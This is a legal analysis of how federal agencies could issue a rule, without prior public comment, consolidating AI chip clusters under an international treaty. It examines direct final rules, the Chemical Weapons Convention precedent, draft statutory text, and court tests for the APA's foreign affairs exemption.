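Congress sometimes attaches conditions to a faster procedure, and the Fifth Circuit strictly enforced one on August 11, 2026. The Energy Policy and Conservation Act lets the Department of Energy issue appliance efficiency standards as a "direct final rule", without taking comments first. The department must first receive a joint statement recommending the standard from people "fairly representative of relevant points of view". The act gives manufacturers, states and efficiency advocates as examples. After issuing the rule, the department must take comments for at least 110 days, and must withdraw the rule if an adverse comment "may provide a reasonable basis" for doing so.

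In February 2024 the department used this procedure for household stoves and ovens, a year after its ordinary proposal drew heavy criticism. Industry groups and environmental advocates signed the joint statement, but no state did. A group of states filed adverse comments on the last day allowed, and the department rejected them that August.

Judge Andrew Oldham (2026), in *State of Mississippi v. Department of Energy*, held that the department should have withdrawn the rule. The department knew from the earlier proposal that many states objected, yet it obtained a joint statement without them. It pointed to supporting comments from agencies in California, Massachusetts and New York. Oldham replied that these comments came after the joint statement and were not part of it, and that three state agencies did not fairly represent the states. The objecting states had also raised a reasonable doubt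 about the ban on one type of power supply, because the department had not considered whether the more complex replacement would fail more often. The court granted the petition to set the rule aside and sent the matter back to the department. Judge Haynes, concurring in part, would only have told the department to reconsider.

The decision shows the risk of vague conditions, although the comparison with chips is imperfect because Congress designed direct final rules for standards that hardly anyone opposes. If Congress allowed a fast consolidation rule only after consultation with "representative" chip owners, any owner left out could argue that the agency never had the power to issue it. A condition that a judge can verify from a single document, such as a presidential certification that the treaty has entered into force, would be safer.

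The parties also disputed when the 60-day limit for lawsuits began. The department counted from publication, which would have put the deadline 50 days before the comment period ended. Oldham counted from the department's rejection of the states' comments. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Notice and Comment in the Trump Administration* (2026) explains that an interim final rule is open to challenge from the start because it is already a final agency action. If Congress put a time limit on lawsuits over a consolidation rule, it should specify which event begins the period.

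### The Chemical Weapons Convention as a precedent

The closest treaty precedent is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which also required private companies to declare what they held and admit international inspectors. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee, its drafters set a minimum of two years between the opening for signature and entry into force, partly to give countries time to pass implementing legislation. President Clinton sent the treaty to the Senate in November 1993, but the United States did not ratify it until April 25, 1997, four days before it took effect. The country still had no implementing statute at that point.

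The first industry declarations were due by July 1997. The United States announced in May 2000 that it had submitted its information, almost three years late.

| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Entry into force to implementing statute | April 29, 1997, to October 21, 1998 | 540 |
| Statute to proposed rule | October 21, 1998, to July 21, 1999 | 273 |
| Proposed rule to interim rule | July 21 to December 30, 1999 | 162 |
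| Interim rule to announcement of US declarations | December 30, 1999, to May 8, 2000 | 130 |

Nearly half of the 1,105 days passed before there was a statute to implement. The Arms Control Association blamed years of delay and disputes between agencies, and noted that an executive order on implementation came only in June 1999. Public comment contributed less to the delay. Even if Commerce had skipped the 162 days between its proposed and interim rules, the declarations would have been more than two years late. Still, that period is longer than the 120 days in MIRI's draft.

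The comments improved the rule. The Bureau of Export Administration (now BIS) answered 18 respondents in its *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations*, issued on December 30, 1999. It clarified which government-owned sites the rule covered, agreed to take companies' questions by email, and reworded a provision on covering up equipment during inspections after a respondent objected that companies would need the government team's agreement.

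The same bureau had handled the export side of the treaty differently. In May 1999 it published *Implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention; Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1999) as an interim rule, which took effect the same day. It published a proposal first for the duties on domestic companies, and it did not claim the foreign affairs exemption in the interim rule that followed. An owner who challenged a quickly issued chip rule could cite that proposal as evidence that Commerce once thought public comment was compatible with a treaty of this kind. The government could reply that the declarations were already two years overdue when the proposal came out, so the episode is weak evidence of what an agency can do in 120 days.

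For chips, the surest way to avoid a repeat would be to draft the implementing bill alongside the treaty. The President could also delay the final step of ratification until Congress passed the bill, so that the 120 days would not begin before the agency had authority.

### Illustrative statutory text

The following sentences illustrate how Congress could combine an interim-rule mandate with an express exemption. A full bill would also need definitions, penalties, compensation terms and a provision addressing the Paperwork Reduction Act.

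> (a) Not later than 15 days after the Agreement enters into force for the United States, the Secretary of Commerce shall publish, as an interim final rule effective on publication, requirements for declaring covered chip clusters and placing them in declared facilities.
>
> (b) Sections 553 and 801(a)(3) of title 5, United States Code, shall not apply to the interim final rule, or to an amendment that the Secretary finds necessary to carry out a change made under the Agreement to the definition of a covered chip cluster. Chapter 7 of that title shall apply to both.
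>
> (c) The Secretary shall accept public comments on the interim final rule for 60 days after publication and, not later than 270 days after publication, issue a final rule that responds to the significant comments.

Clause (a) supplies both the power to regulate and the special procedure that succeeded in *Asiana*. The 15-day period is based on the assumption that Commerce has drafted the rule during ratification, and it leaves owners 105 days to comply. Commerce does not have to consult anyone or make a finding before it publishes, so a challenger could not argue, as the states did about stoves, that the agency had not met the conditions for skipping public comment.

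Clause (b) names the sections it displaces, which removes any argument under section 559. Displacing section 801(a)(3) removes the Congressional Review Act's 60-day delay, but Commerce would still have to send the rule to Congress. The exemption for amendments lets Commerce follow an urgent change in the threshold, but the Secretary has to adopt the change before it binds an American owner. The reference to chapter 7 keeps ordinary judicial review, which leaves some risk that a court will block the rule before the treaty deadline.

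Clause (c) deals with a question that *Asiana* left open. Sentelle thought that the APA probably applied again once the FAA had issued its interim rule, which might mean that a final rule needed a new proposal. Clause (c) lets Commerce rely on the comments on the interim rule instead of issuing a new proposal, but requires it to answer them. Without that duty, Commerce could leave them unanswered, as BIS has done with the Affiliates Rule. The deadline is weaker than it looks, because courts often give agencies extra time when they miss one. Congress could strengthen it by making the interim rule expire after 270 days, but if Commerce were late, American owners could take their chips back and the United States would be in breach of the treaty.

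## The foreign affairs exemption and the tests courts apply

If Congress authorized a consolidation rule without addressing procedure, the agency would probably turn first to the foreign affairs exemption, which removes more of section 553's requirements than the good-cause exception does. The exemption applies "to the extent that there is involved" a foreign affairs function, a phrase the APA does not define. Courts use two main tests to decide whether it applies. Under the undesirable-consequences test, a rule qualifies if public rulemaking would provoke definitely undesirable international consequences. Under the clearly-and-directly test, a rule qualifies if its subject clearly and directly involves a foreign affairs function. Judges took both tests from congressional committee reports written while the APA was pending, not from the statute itself.

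### How Congress arrived at the wording

In *The Lost History of the APA's Foreign Affairs Exception*, Migala (2024) traced the phrase through the National Archives and the records of the American Bar Association (ABA), whose committee on administrative law drafted the APA's forerunners. Migala wrote in a personal capacity but is a lawyer at the State Department, which has long been the exemption's main user.

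The committee began work in 1933, as the New Deal was creating new agencies. Its chairman, O.R. McGuire, wanted courts to review the facts behind agency decisions, but in a March 1936 article he made exceptions for disputes "involving foreign relations" and for the conduct of the army and navy in wartime. That December, in *United States v. Curtiss-Wright Export Corp.*, the Supreme Court upheld a law letting the President trigger a ban on certain arms exports. The Court reasoned that the President needed more freedom in "foreign affairs" than at home, partly because diplomacy depends on secrecy and confidential sources.

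Six months later the committee's draft bill exempted "the conduct of foreign affairs by the Department of State" from judicial review. By September 1937 the committee had deleted the reference to State, which opened the exemption to any agency. The ABA's delegates then applied it to the whole bill, including the rulemaking procedures. Migala infers that the committee borrowed the phrase from *Curtiss-Wright*. The committee never cited the case on this point, but the timing fits, and the phrase was rare in court opinions before then.

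When the bill reached Congress in 1939, William Vallance, a State Department lawyer, told a House subcommittee that the exception was too narrow. Vallance warned that a court might treat issuing a passport to an American as a domestic matter and granting a visa as a question of immigration law. Congress responded by exempting the State Department by name.

That solution left out other agencies with foreign duties. President Roosevelt vetoed the bill in December 1940, partly because it would have required the Treasury's Foreign Funds Control, the predecessor of OFAC, to give advance notice of its regulations. The office froze foreign-owned assets in the United States. In the debate on the veto, a member of the House warned that Hitler could have moved those assets out of the country during a ten-day hearing period.

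A 1941 bill went back to exempting functions, but an agency could skip the rulemaking procedures for foreign affairs only if it expressly found them contrary to the public interest. It also had to publish that finding unless the President directed otherwise. The next draft, prepared by the ABA committee in 1943, omitted this condition and became the APA. This history helps the government when a challenger objects that a rule gives no reasons for using the exemption, because Congress had considered a version that required them.

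The bill introduced in January 1945 exempted rulemaking where "there is directly involved any military, naval, or diplomatic function". In February Joseph Grew, the acting secretary of state, wrote to the Senate Judiciary Committee that "diplomatic function" was too narrow. The committee's revised draft in May replaced "diplomatic" with "foreign affairs" and cut "directly" from "directly involved". Migala found no other letter asking for the change to "foreign affairs" and so credits Grew with it. The archives seem to hold no comparable explanation of why the committee cut "directly".

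The committee reports, however, described the exemption narrowly. In November 1945 the Senate committee wrote that the phrase should not be "loosely interpreted" to cover everything that crosses a border. It meant affairs that "so affect relations with other governments" that, for example, public rulemaking would clearly provoke "definitely undesirable international consequences". The committee added that the exempt subject must be "directly involved", although it had deleted the word "directly" from the bill. In May 1946 the House committee went further, requiring that the subject be "clearly and directly involved".

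Attorney General Tom Clark read the exemption much more broadly that August, two months after the APA became law. He advised agencies that it covered most of what the State Department did, as well as the foreign affairs functions of any other agency.

Migala, drawing on the historian George Shepherd, treats the reports as an attempt to get courts to impose limits that the administration would not have accepted in the bill. Clark's memorandum deserves some of the same suspicion, because Clark headed the department that defends agencies in court. The statute's text is better evidence than either, and it favors the government on the word "directly", but it does not define a foreign affairs function.

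### The undesirable-consequences test

At first, courts seldom considered the exemption. Migala counted six cases from 1946 to 1979 that dealt with it in substance, and only one of them, about an immigration rule, held that it did not apply.

*Yassini v. Crosland* (1980) arose from the Iran hostage crisis, when the immigration service withdrew permission for some Iranians to delay their departure from the United States. The Ninth Circuit accepted that the exemption applied after reading affidavits from senior officials. But the judges worried that the exemption would become "distended" if it covered the immigration service's work generally, so they turned the Senate committee's example into a requirement. In later cases, the government had to show that following the ordinary procedure would provoke definitely undesirable international consequences.

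The Federal Circuit, which hears appeals in customs and trade cases, found such consequences in *American Association of Exporters and Importers v. United States* (1985), a challenge to textile import quotas. The court reasoned that advance notice would lead importers to rush goods into the country before a quota took effect, and that a comment requirement would hamper the President's use of quotas in foreign policy.

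In *Rajah v. Mukasey* (2008), the Second Circuit considered a program, set up after the September 11 attacks, that required men from certain, mostly Muslim, countries to register with the immigration authorities. The court said that public rulemaking could reveal sensitive foreign intelligence, lead to a public debate over why some countries' citizens were dangerous, and slow down the government's defenses. It also held that a rule need not state these harms. The government can therefore supply evidence of them after someone sues, and Migala suggests that it could do so in a sealed declaration from a senior official.

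The courts in these cases required very different amounts of proof. The second reason in *American Association of Exporters* would cover almost any trade measure that a President cared about, and the court did not require proof that a particular foreign government would react badly. Judge Jones required much more in the 3D-printed gun case, and the State Department lost on this point. Even a drafter who knows that a court uses this test therefore does not know how much evidence it will require.

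### The clearly-and-directly test

The Court of International Trade, the trial court for customs and trade disputes, used the House committee's language in *Mast Industries v. Regan* (1984), a case about textile imports. The D.C. Circuit had already applied the same language in 1978 to a separate exemption in section 553(a)(2), which covers matters such as government grants and benefits. Trial judges in Washington have since applied it to the foreign affairs exemption.

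One of those judges, Timothy Kelly, decided *Capital Area Immigrants' Rights Coalition v. Trump* in 2020. The challenged rule denied asylum to most people who reached the southern border after passing through another country without seeking protection there. The government linked the rule to its negotiations with Mexico and Central American countries. Kelly held that a rule about who could receive asylum in the United States did not clearly and directly involve foreign affairs merely because it might help diplomats later. He also noted that a test based on the consequences of delay could merge the foreign affairs exemption with the good-cause exception.

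*E.B. v. U.S. Department of State* (2022) extended this approach to visa rules, which State had treated as exempt for decades. Each year the government holds a lottery for immigrant visas, open to people from countries that send few immigrants to the United States. In 2019 State began requiring most entrants to hold a valid passport when they applied, without first taking comments. The court looked up "foreign affairs" in a 1945 dictionary and rejected the undesirable-consequences test as "unmoored" from the statute. It then applied the clearly-and-directly test as the general law of the circuit and ruled against State. Migala points out that both tests come from the same House report, though the court faulted only the undesirable-consequences test for that origin.

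By its own count, State had invoked the exemption for visa rules 220 times since 1946. That record did not persuade the court to uphold the passport rule, but it helped State when the plaintiffs asked for attorney's fees in 2023. The court found that State's position had been "substantially justified", partly because the law on the exemption was so undeveloped.

Under the clearly-and-directly test, judges don't have to predict how foreign governments would have reacted to a comment period. Its weakness is that it measures how closely a rule is connected to a foreign affairs function but doesn't define that function. The *E.B.* court used a dictionary to define it, and another judge could read the same definition more broadly.

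### How the circuits divide

The Second Circuit has combined elements of both tests. In *City of New York v. Permanent Mission of India* (2010), the city wanted to collect property taxes on buildings where foreign missions housed their staff. The State Department had exempted the buildings without taking comments. The court held that diplomatic relations and the regulation of foreign missions are "quintessential" foreign affairs functions, so the government did not have to prove any undesirable consequences. It reserved that inquiry for areas such as immigration law, which affect foreign relations only indirectly. The court also refused to treat the phrase about consequences as a definition, describing it as an illustration.

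Migala's survey of the case law to the end of 2023 found the following pattern.

| Court | Approach |
|---|---|
| Ninth and Eleventh Circuits | Usually the undesirable-consequences test |
| Federal Circuit | The undesirable-consequences test, though the trade court below it has also used the clearly-and-directly test |
| Second Circuit | No proof of consequences for core functions; case-by-case inquiry for the rest |
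| Fourth Circuit | No stated test; in 1981 it called the foreign affairs role in the Iranian measures "obvious" |
| Trial courts in Washington, D.C. | The clearly-and-directly test or no particular test |
| Federal trial court in Massachusetts | A version of the clearly-and-directly test that follows the Second Circuit |

The other circuits had not chosen a test. Courts in California and New York could apply different tests to the same nationwide rule. But the choice of test does not always change the result. The Ninth and Fourth Circuits both upheld the measures against Iranians, although only the Ninth asked about consequences.

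### Tariffs on China: the Section 301 cases

The most thorough recent treatment of the exemption comes from a dispute over tariffs. Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 lets the Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR) impose tariffs in response to unfair foreign trade practices. In 2018, USTR placed 25% tariffs on $50 billion of Chinese imports. After China retaliated, USTR added tariffs on another $200 billion of goods (List 3), and later added tariffs on about $120 billion more (List 4A).

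USTR asked for comments on both lists and received more than 6,000 on the first and almost 3,000 on the second. Eleven days after the deadline for written comments, President Trump announced that the List 3 tariffs would go ahead. HMTX Industries, which imports vinyl flooring from China, and several other companies filed the first of more than 3,600 cases. They argued that USTR had exceeded its powers and had not properly answered the comments.

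The government invoked the foreign affairs exemption to defeat the complaint about USTR's responses to comments. The Trade Act has its own comment requirement, but in the government's view it did not oblige USTR to give a reasoned reply. If the exemption made section 553 inapplicable, the court would not need to judge the quality of USTR's responses. The government argued that the tariffs qualified because they were part of the President's "overall political agenda concerning relations with another country".

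A three-judge panel of the Court of International Trade rejected this claim in *In re Section 301 Cases* (2022). Chief Judge Mark Barnett called it "entirely post hoc" because USTR had published its plans, taken comments and held hearings at every stage without mentioning the exemption. The panel also distinguished *Mast*, which had treated agreements with foreign governments as foreign affairs functions, because the United States and China concluded their trade deal only after USTR had issued both lists. It also found that a connection to the President's agenda did not amount to a definitely undesirable international consequence.

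The panel agreed with the importers that USTR had not answered the main comments, including those about harm to the American economy. It left the tariffs in force but told USTR to explain its decision, and in 2023 it accepted the agency's fuller explanation.

The importers appealed, and the government raised the exemption again, arguing that revealing its strategy during trade negotiations could have damaged the talks. In the Federal Circuit's *HMTX Industries LLC v. United States* (2025), Judge Todd Hughes replied that the government had revealed its strategy anyway and had expressed no concern about doing so until the companies sued. The court also declined to exempt every rule related to ongoing trade negotiations, especially where the governing statute requires public comment. It upheld the tariffs because the Trade Act authorized them and USTR had by then answered the comments. The litigation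 ended on June 15, 2026, when the Supreme Court declined to hear the importers' appeal, according to the docket for *HMTX Industries, LLC, et al. v. United States, et al.* (2026). The refusal left the Federal Circuit's ruling in place without endorsing it.

*Administrative Procedure Act* (2023), an unsigned comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, argues that the trade court narrowed the precedents it claimed to follow without acknowledging it. Importers have the same reason to rush goods into the country before a tariff as before a quota, and the comment cites research showing that imports surged before another of the administration's early tariffs. Under *American Association of Exporters*, the risk of such a surge should have been enough for the exemption to apply.

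The comment nonetheless approves of the outcome. Any regulation that affects a market may prompt people to act before it takes effect, whether or not another country is involved. The good-cause exception already addresses that problem and requires the agency to give reasons that a court can review. The same reasoning applies to AI chips, because the fear that owners would hide their chips during a public comment period also concerns domestic behavior. A court that accepted the comment's reasoning would expect the agency to raise that fear under the good-cause exception.

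*HMTX* only partly supports a challenge to a consolidation rule. USTR had taken comments and then claimed the exemption to avoid responding to them, and its statute required it to hear from the public. An agency that claimed the exemption from the start, under a statute that did not mention comment, would have neither problem. But the court also refused to accept that a link to diplomacy is enough by itself, and that reasoning would still apply.

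### Migala's case against both tests

Migala argues that courts have turned commentary into law. The Senate committee introduced "undesirable international consequences" with the words "for example", so it was describing one way a function might affect relations with other governments, not a condition every function must meet. The clearly-and-directly test has a different defect, since it restores a word the drafters had removed.

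Migala reads the foreign affairs exemption as depending on a rule's subject, and the good-cause exception as depending on the effects of delay. On this reading, courts that demand proof of harm merge two exemptions that Congress kept separate. Agencies have responded by writing long justifications where one sentence used to be enough, and by claiming both exemptions for the same reason.

Migala would keep the Second Circuit's structure but change what goes into each part. Courts would accept established foreign affairs functions without further proof. An agency could show that a function was established by pointing to several kinds of evidence:

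- the functions that the State Department listed for the Senate in 1945, among them passports, visas and arms exports
- decades of similar rules that nobody challenged
- a statute that describes the function as foreign affairs or foreign policy
- a longstanding regulation that does the same, of which Migala found only three, on arms exports, arms imports and sanctions
- an international agreement or arrangement, binding or not, that the rule carries out

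For anything else, a court would weigh eight questions. Some concern the government's needs, such as whether delay would harm foreign policy, whether the reasons for the rule are confidential and whether the rule would affect foreign relations more than incidentally. Others concern the public, including whether people could make informed comments and whether the rule affects liberty or property that the Constitution's Due Process Clause protects. The rest concern how much discretion the Constitution or Congress gives the executive branch, and whether the dispute is a political one that courts should leave alone. Migala gives the questions no fixed weights and concedes that some overlap.

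The textual criticism is persuasive because a court that requires direct involvement is enforcing a word that Congress considered and left out. The words "to the extent" still limit how much of a rule the exemption covers, but they do not set a standard of proof.

Migala's larger claim, that "foreign affairs function" was a term of art that lawyers of the time understood, is harder to accept. In 1939, Vallance was unsure whether the phrase covered passports and visas. In June 1945, after getting the wording he had asked for, Grew told the Senate committee that the phrase "does not have an established meaning" and proposed a definition that named both passports and visas. The committee considered this definition but did not adopt it. Migala reads the committee's interest as broad agreement with State, but a challenger could just as easily argue that the committee rejected State's definition.

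The argument from secrecy also has a weakness. Before 1941, a committee appointed by the Attorney General studied the State Department's work on passports, visas and arms exports, but withheld the results as confidential. Migala infers that the APA's drafters must have thought these subjects exempt. But Migala found nothing particularly sensitive in the files at the National Archives.

Relying on past practice also gives agencies credit for rules that nobody had a reason to contest. Visa applicants overseas rarely have the means to sue over a missing comment period, so 220 unchallenged uses of the exemption may show only that the people affected did not sue. Because AI chip consolidation has no history, Migala's approach would also do little to support a rule on it unless the rule carried out an international agreement.

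### The fear that the exemption would swallow the rule

Migala counts about 40 federal cases that had analyzed the exemption by the end of 2023, seven of them in the previous three years. The number grew as agencies other than the State Department, particularly in immigration, began using the exemption to avoid public comment or to defend rules after someone had sued. Migala accepts that this made courts understandably skeptical and that the exemption cannot be "a blank check".

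Foreign affairs has no obvious boundary. Law professors Claussen and Meyer (2025) observe in *The Trump Admin's Attempt to Redefine a 'Foreign Affairs Function'* that nearly every agency now regulates something with an international side. If an international side were enough to qualify, the exemption could cover rules on imported tomatoes, titanium and telecommunications. Trade rules also create winners and losers at home, as the *Harvard Law Review* comment notes, because a tariff that helps an American manufacturer hurts the companies that import the competing product. Public comment is especially useful for such rules, since the agency may not know who will lose.

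A broad reading of the foreign affairs exemption would also weaken the good-cause exception, because an agency could relabel a worry about delay as a foreign affairs matter and not have to justify it in the rule. Migala would make the exemption depend on the rule's subject, so fear of delay alone would not exempt an ordinary domestic rule. This works only if courts can agree on which subjects qualify, and visas have already proved contentious.

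### Secretary Rubio's determination

In 2025 the State Department tried to settle the question with a determination. Secretary of State Rubio (2025) signed it on February 21, declaring that all efforts by any federal agency to control people's immigration status, or the movement of people, goods, services, data and technology across US borders, "constitute a foreign affairs function of the United States" under the APA. The department published it on March 14 as Public Notice 12682, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DOS adopts expansive view that all efforts by any government agency regarding* (2025).

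The notice justified this in a few paragraphs. It cited migrants, drug trafficking, spies, weapons and technology as dangers of an uncontrolled border, and described protecting Americans from foreign threats as the secretary's primary duty in foreign affairs. Early coverage, such as Bloomberg Government's *Rubio Declares Immigration Regulations Exempt From Public Notice* (2025), focused on immigration, but the wording also covers tariffs and export controls.

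In October 2025 the Department of Homeland Security invoked both the foreign affairs exemption and the good-cause exception for an interim final rule on work permits. The rule ended the automatic extensions that had let many immigrants keep working while their permit renewals were pending. It immediately affected people already in the United States and their employers, which shows that an agency may try to use the foreign affairs exemption even for a rule whose immediate effects are domestic.

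Claussen and Meyer expect courts to reject Rubio's reading. They argue that the notice accomplishes little on its own, because anyone harmed by a rule can still sue, and a judge must then decide whether the exemption applies. They think its practical purpose is to make emergency relief harder to win. A court asked to freeze a rule at the start of a case considers whether the challenger is likely to succeed, and a plausible claim to the exemption makes success look less likely. The government has a considerable incentive to seek this advantage. They report that during the first Trump administration, courts set aside the challenged agency action in 192 of 246 cases, mostly for procedural failures or poor reasoning.

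The professors also point to *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, the Supreme Court's 2024 decision against general deference to agencies. Even before then, courts would have had little reason to defer to the determination, because the State Department has no special responsibility for the APA, which governs all agencies. *Loper Bright* still lets judges give respectful weight to an agency's interpretation, particularly if it dates from around the statute's enactment and has stayed consistent. Attorney General Clark's 1946 memorandum meets the first condition and State's long practice on visas arguably meets both, but the determination, issued 79 years after the APA, meets neither.

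Migala's history, which generally favors the government, also counts against Rubio. Carl McFarland, who wrote the 1941 bill and later led the ABA committee that drafted the APA, answered complaints from the customs and immigration services at a Senate hearing. He pointed to a separate exception for customs and agreed to add a new one for immigration, but did not tell either service that the foreign affairs exception already protected it. He was discussing formal hearings, not rulemaking, but he evidently did not think that controlling the entry of goods and people was always a foreign affairs function.

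Six months after the State Department published the determination, the Federal Circuit refused to apply the exemption in *HMTX*, a case about goods entering the country. The court did not mention the determination, but that omission proves little, because USTR had imposed the tariffs years earlier and the court relied heavily on how USTR had acted when it imposed them.

Even if courts accepted the determination in full, it would do little to exempt the domestic requirements at the core of a consolidation rule. It covers transfers "across the borders of the United States", and an order to move chips between two buildings in Ohio involves no such transfer. The determination also refers only to sections 553 and 554, on rulemaking and formal hearings, so it leaves judicial review in place.

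## Which parts of a consolidation rule would qualify as foreign affairs

The government's claim to the exemption is strongest when a rule carries out an agreement with another country. In *E.B. v. U.S. Department of State* (2022), Judge Kelly of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled against the State Department over its visa rule, but gave rules that carry out such agreements as an example of the "heartland cases" that qualify. A consolidation rule would carry out an agreement, but it would probably also contain provisions that the agreement did not require.

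### Rules that carry out an agreement

AM radio signals travel much farther at night, when the upper atmosphere reflects them back to earth. In the 1960s about half of American AM stations therefore had daytime-only licenses, although an old rule let many of them start at 4 a.m. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) found that at least half of these early broadcasts broke US commitments to Canada under a treaty that the Senate had approved in 1960. It proposed a new rule, heard from some 300 stations, negotiated a second agreement with Canada and issued its decision in June 1967.

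In *WBEN, Inc. v. United States of America* (1968), two radio stations complained to the Second Circuit that the FCC had not given them proper notice of the limits it finally chose. One station, in Edmonds, Washington, was limited to 58 watts before sunrise, a cap that the new agreement with Canada required. Judge Henry Friendly found the FCC "on firm ground" in claiming the foreign affairs exemption for that cap. The other station, in Nebraska, could no longer start broadcasting before 6 a.m. The FCC said the agreement required this too, but Friendly called that claim "dubious". The agreement allowed broadcasts after 6 a.m. on easier terms and did not explicitly forbid earlier ones. The Nebraska station still lost, because the FCC's original notice had been broad enough to cover the change.

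The textile case of 1984 concerned import quotas that the United States had negotiated with individual countries. The government said that exporters who had used up one country's quota were sending nearly finished goods to a second country for minor sewing or packaging, then shipping them under the second country's quota. The Customs Service responded with interim regulations that redefined a product's country of origin. Importers estimated that the rules could cost $1.6 billion in retail sales.

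In *Mast Industries, Inc. v. Regan*, Judge DiCarlo held that the foreign affairs exemption depends on what a regulation does, not on which statute authorizes it. He rejected the government's argument that every regulation issued under its textile-agreement statute was exempt, because Customs could then skip comment on textile rules "even if entirely domestic in impact". But he found the challenged regulations exempt to the extent that they defined or altered the quotas. The importers' claim that the regulations violated the textile agreements did not change this, because in his view breaking an international commitment is as much a foreign affairs function as negotiating one.

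The most useful precedent for a case in Washington, D.C., concerns the recognition of Mexican truck drivers' licenses. In November 1991 the US transportation secretary signed a memorandum with Mexico in which each country agreed to recognize the other's commercial driving licenses. The Federal Highway Administration carried it out in July 1992 by adding one sentence to a footnote in its regulations, without taking public comments. The Teamsters union sued, fearing more competition and less safe roads.

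In *International Brotherhood of Teamsters v. Pena* (1994), Judge Williams upheld the rule for the D.C. Circuit. He wrote that the part the union challenged "did no more than implement" the memorandum, and that without it the United States would have been "reneging on international obligations". He compared the rule to the 58-watt cap because both dealt with a problem that two countries had to solve together.

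The union also argued that the highway safety statute created a separate duty to take comments, because it required the agency to issue regulations "in accordance with section 553". Williams replied that the phrase brought in section 553's exceptions along with its requirements, so similar wording in a chip statute would not take the exemption away. The union's argument from the agency's own regulations was stronger, because they promised public notice and had no exception for foreign affairs. The agency won on this point only because those regulations allowed it to skip notice for good cause, and it had stated in the rule that it expected no useful comments. An agency preparing a chip rule should check whether its own regulations make a similar promise.

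### Orders to American owners about American property

A university in Ohio could object to these precedents because the consolidation rule would govern what an American institution does with equipment that it keeps in the United States and uses for its own research. In *E.B.*, Kelly warned against this kind of stretch, giving the example of an agency that claims the exemption for a rule on domestic production because the rule affects trade talks. Migala observes that courts are tempted to judge a rule with large domestic effects by those effects alone and disregard its subject.

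The 58-watt cap limited an American company's transmitter on American soil, and the exemption still applied because the United States had promised Canada the limit. Agencies have also used the exemption for domestic controls. In 2021 the Drug Enforcement Administration relied on it when it placed isotonitazene, a synthetic opioid, in the most restricted class of drugs to carry out an international convention. That is an agency's practice, not a court ruling, so the radio case is the stronger evidence. Together they suggest that the location of the property does not decide whether the exemption applies.

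The radio precedent is also weaker because a strong signal from Edmonds could interfere with a Canadian station, whereas a cluster in Ohio does not physically disturb anything abroad. The government would answer that the parties made the treaty because a dangerous AI system could harm all of them wherever it was trained, and that no country would give up its clusters while others kept theirs. This fits Williams's description of a problem requiring coordination, provided the court accepts the treaty's premise. Negotiators could help by stating that premise in the preamble.

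The burden on owners is a harder problem for the government. The Edmonds station kept its transmitter, and the FCC had heard from hundreds of broadcasters before it acted. The truck rule took nothing from any American, although it exposed some to competition. Neither case involved an order to hand over equipment. Stressing the treaty's importance would not help the government either, because DiCarlo refused to exempt everything connected with the textile program.

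A better argument starts from the purpose of public comment. Kelly reasoned in *E.B.* that comments are unlikely to affect a rule that the United States has already committed to by agreement. If the treaty requires a cluster of 24 H100s to be in a declared facility, no comment from its owner can change that. But this argument covers only what the treaty itself settles.

### Dividing a rule with the words "to the extent"

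Section 553 exempts a rule only "to the extent" that it involves a foreign affairs function, so a court can exempt some provisions and not others. Friendly considered the power cap and the starting time separately, although both came from the same FCC decision. DiCarlo reviewed the Customs regulations one by one and found five exempt.

He upheld three others on a different ground. They left Customs officials free to decide what to do in each case, which made them "general statements of policy", which the APA exempts from notice and comment. Customs had originally made one of the three mandatory, but eight weeks later, while the importers' lawsuits were pending, it reworded the provision to say that a district director "may" ask for certain evidence.

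These cases suggest that the exemption probably applies to a provision of a chip rule if the treaty has already settled what an owner might want to dispute. The exemption is doubtful if the treaty leaves that decision to the United States, because comments could still change it. No court has stated the test this way, but it explains why Friendly treated the 58 watts and the 6 a.m. start differently.

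The government might argue that the rule should not be divided into parts. The D.C. Circuit's test, which Kelly applied in *E.B.*, is whether foreign affairs are clearly and directly involved in "the regulatory effort at issue". An agency could describe moving chips, fining owners who refuse and paying those who comply as a single effort. That reading is hard to reconcile with the same circuit's instruction to read the APA's exceptions narrowly, and it would let an agency exempt almost any domestic measure by attaching it to a treaty duty.

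### The main provisions under both tests

The table assumes that a binding treaty with terms like those in MIRI's draft has entered into force. No court has considered such a rule, so the assessments are the author's analysis.

| Provision | Undesirable-consequences test | Clearly-and-directly test |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations for the treaty register | Likely to qualify, with evidence that delay would harm relations | Likely to qualify for the items the treaty lists |
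| Duty to move chips to declared facilities | Could qualify in full, with strong evidence about the deadline | Duty itself probably qualifies; choices left to the United States may not |
| Access for foreign inspectors | Likely to qualify | Likely to qualify |
| Domestic penalty schedule | Unlikely to qualify | Unlikely to qualify unless the treaty sets the penalties |
| Procedures for paying owners | Unlikely to qualify | Unlikely to qualify |
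| Duties stricter than the treaty | Unlikely to qualify | Doubtful, except for measures against evasion |

**Declarations.** A form that covered only the items in the treaty's register would leave little to comment on. The Customs regulations in *Mast* also required paperwork, such as declarations of where and how a manufacturer had processed each product. DiCarlo treated this paperwork as part of the exempt rule because it showed compliance with the new origin requirements. If Commerce also asked owners for their customers' names or their electricity costs, it could not rely on the treaty to justify those questions.

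**Relocation.** The treaty requires every covered cluster to be in a declared facility. It leaves open much of what owners would care about, including which facility receives their chips, who moves first and when chips can stay where they are because their site qualifies as a declared facility. Under the clearly-and-directly test, a court could exempt the treaty duty but require comment on these choices. The undesirable-consequences test might cover both, because it concerns the effects of delay. The government would need to show that a comment period would make the United States miss the deadline and lead other countries to hold back their own chips. A judge who demanded as much proof as Judge Jones did in the 3D-printed gun case might not accept a general prediction that this would happen.

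Admitting foreign inspectors to American sites under a treaty resembles regulating foreign missions, which the Second Circuit considers a core foreign affairs function. Publishing the rule in advance could also reveal how inspectors planned to detect hidden chips. The exemption would not cover every related duty. For example, requiring owners to pay for the inspectors' security might be a purely American choice. Owners would still have their constitutional protection against unreasonable searches.

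**Penalties.** A treaty might require each country to enforce its terms but let national law set the fines. Foreign governments would have little reason to care whether Commerce took comments on charging $10,000 or $50,000 for a late declaration. Commerce could rely at first on penalties that Congress had written into the statute. It could also issue penalty guidelines that left officials real discretion and defend them as a general statement of policy, as Customs did with its reworded provision.

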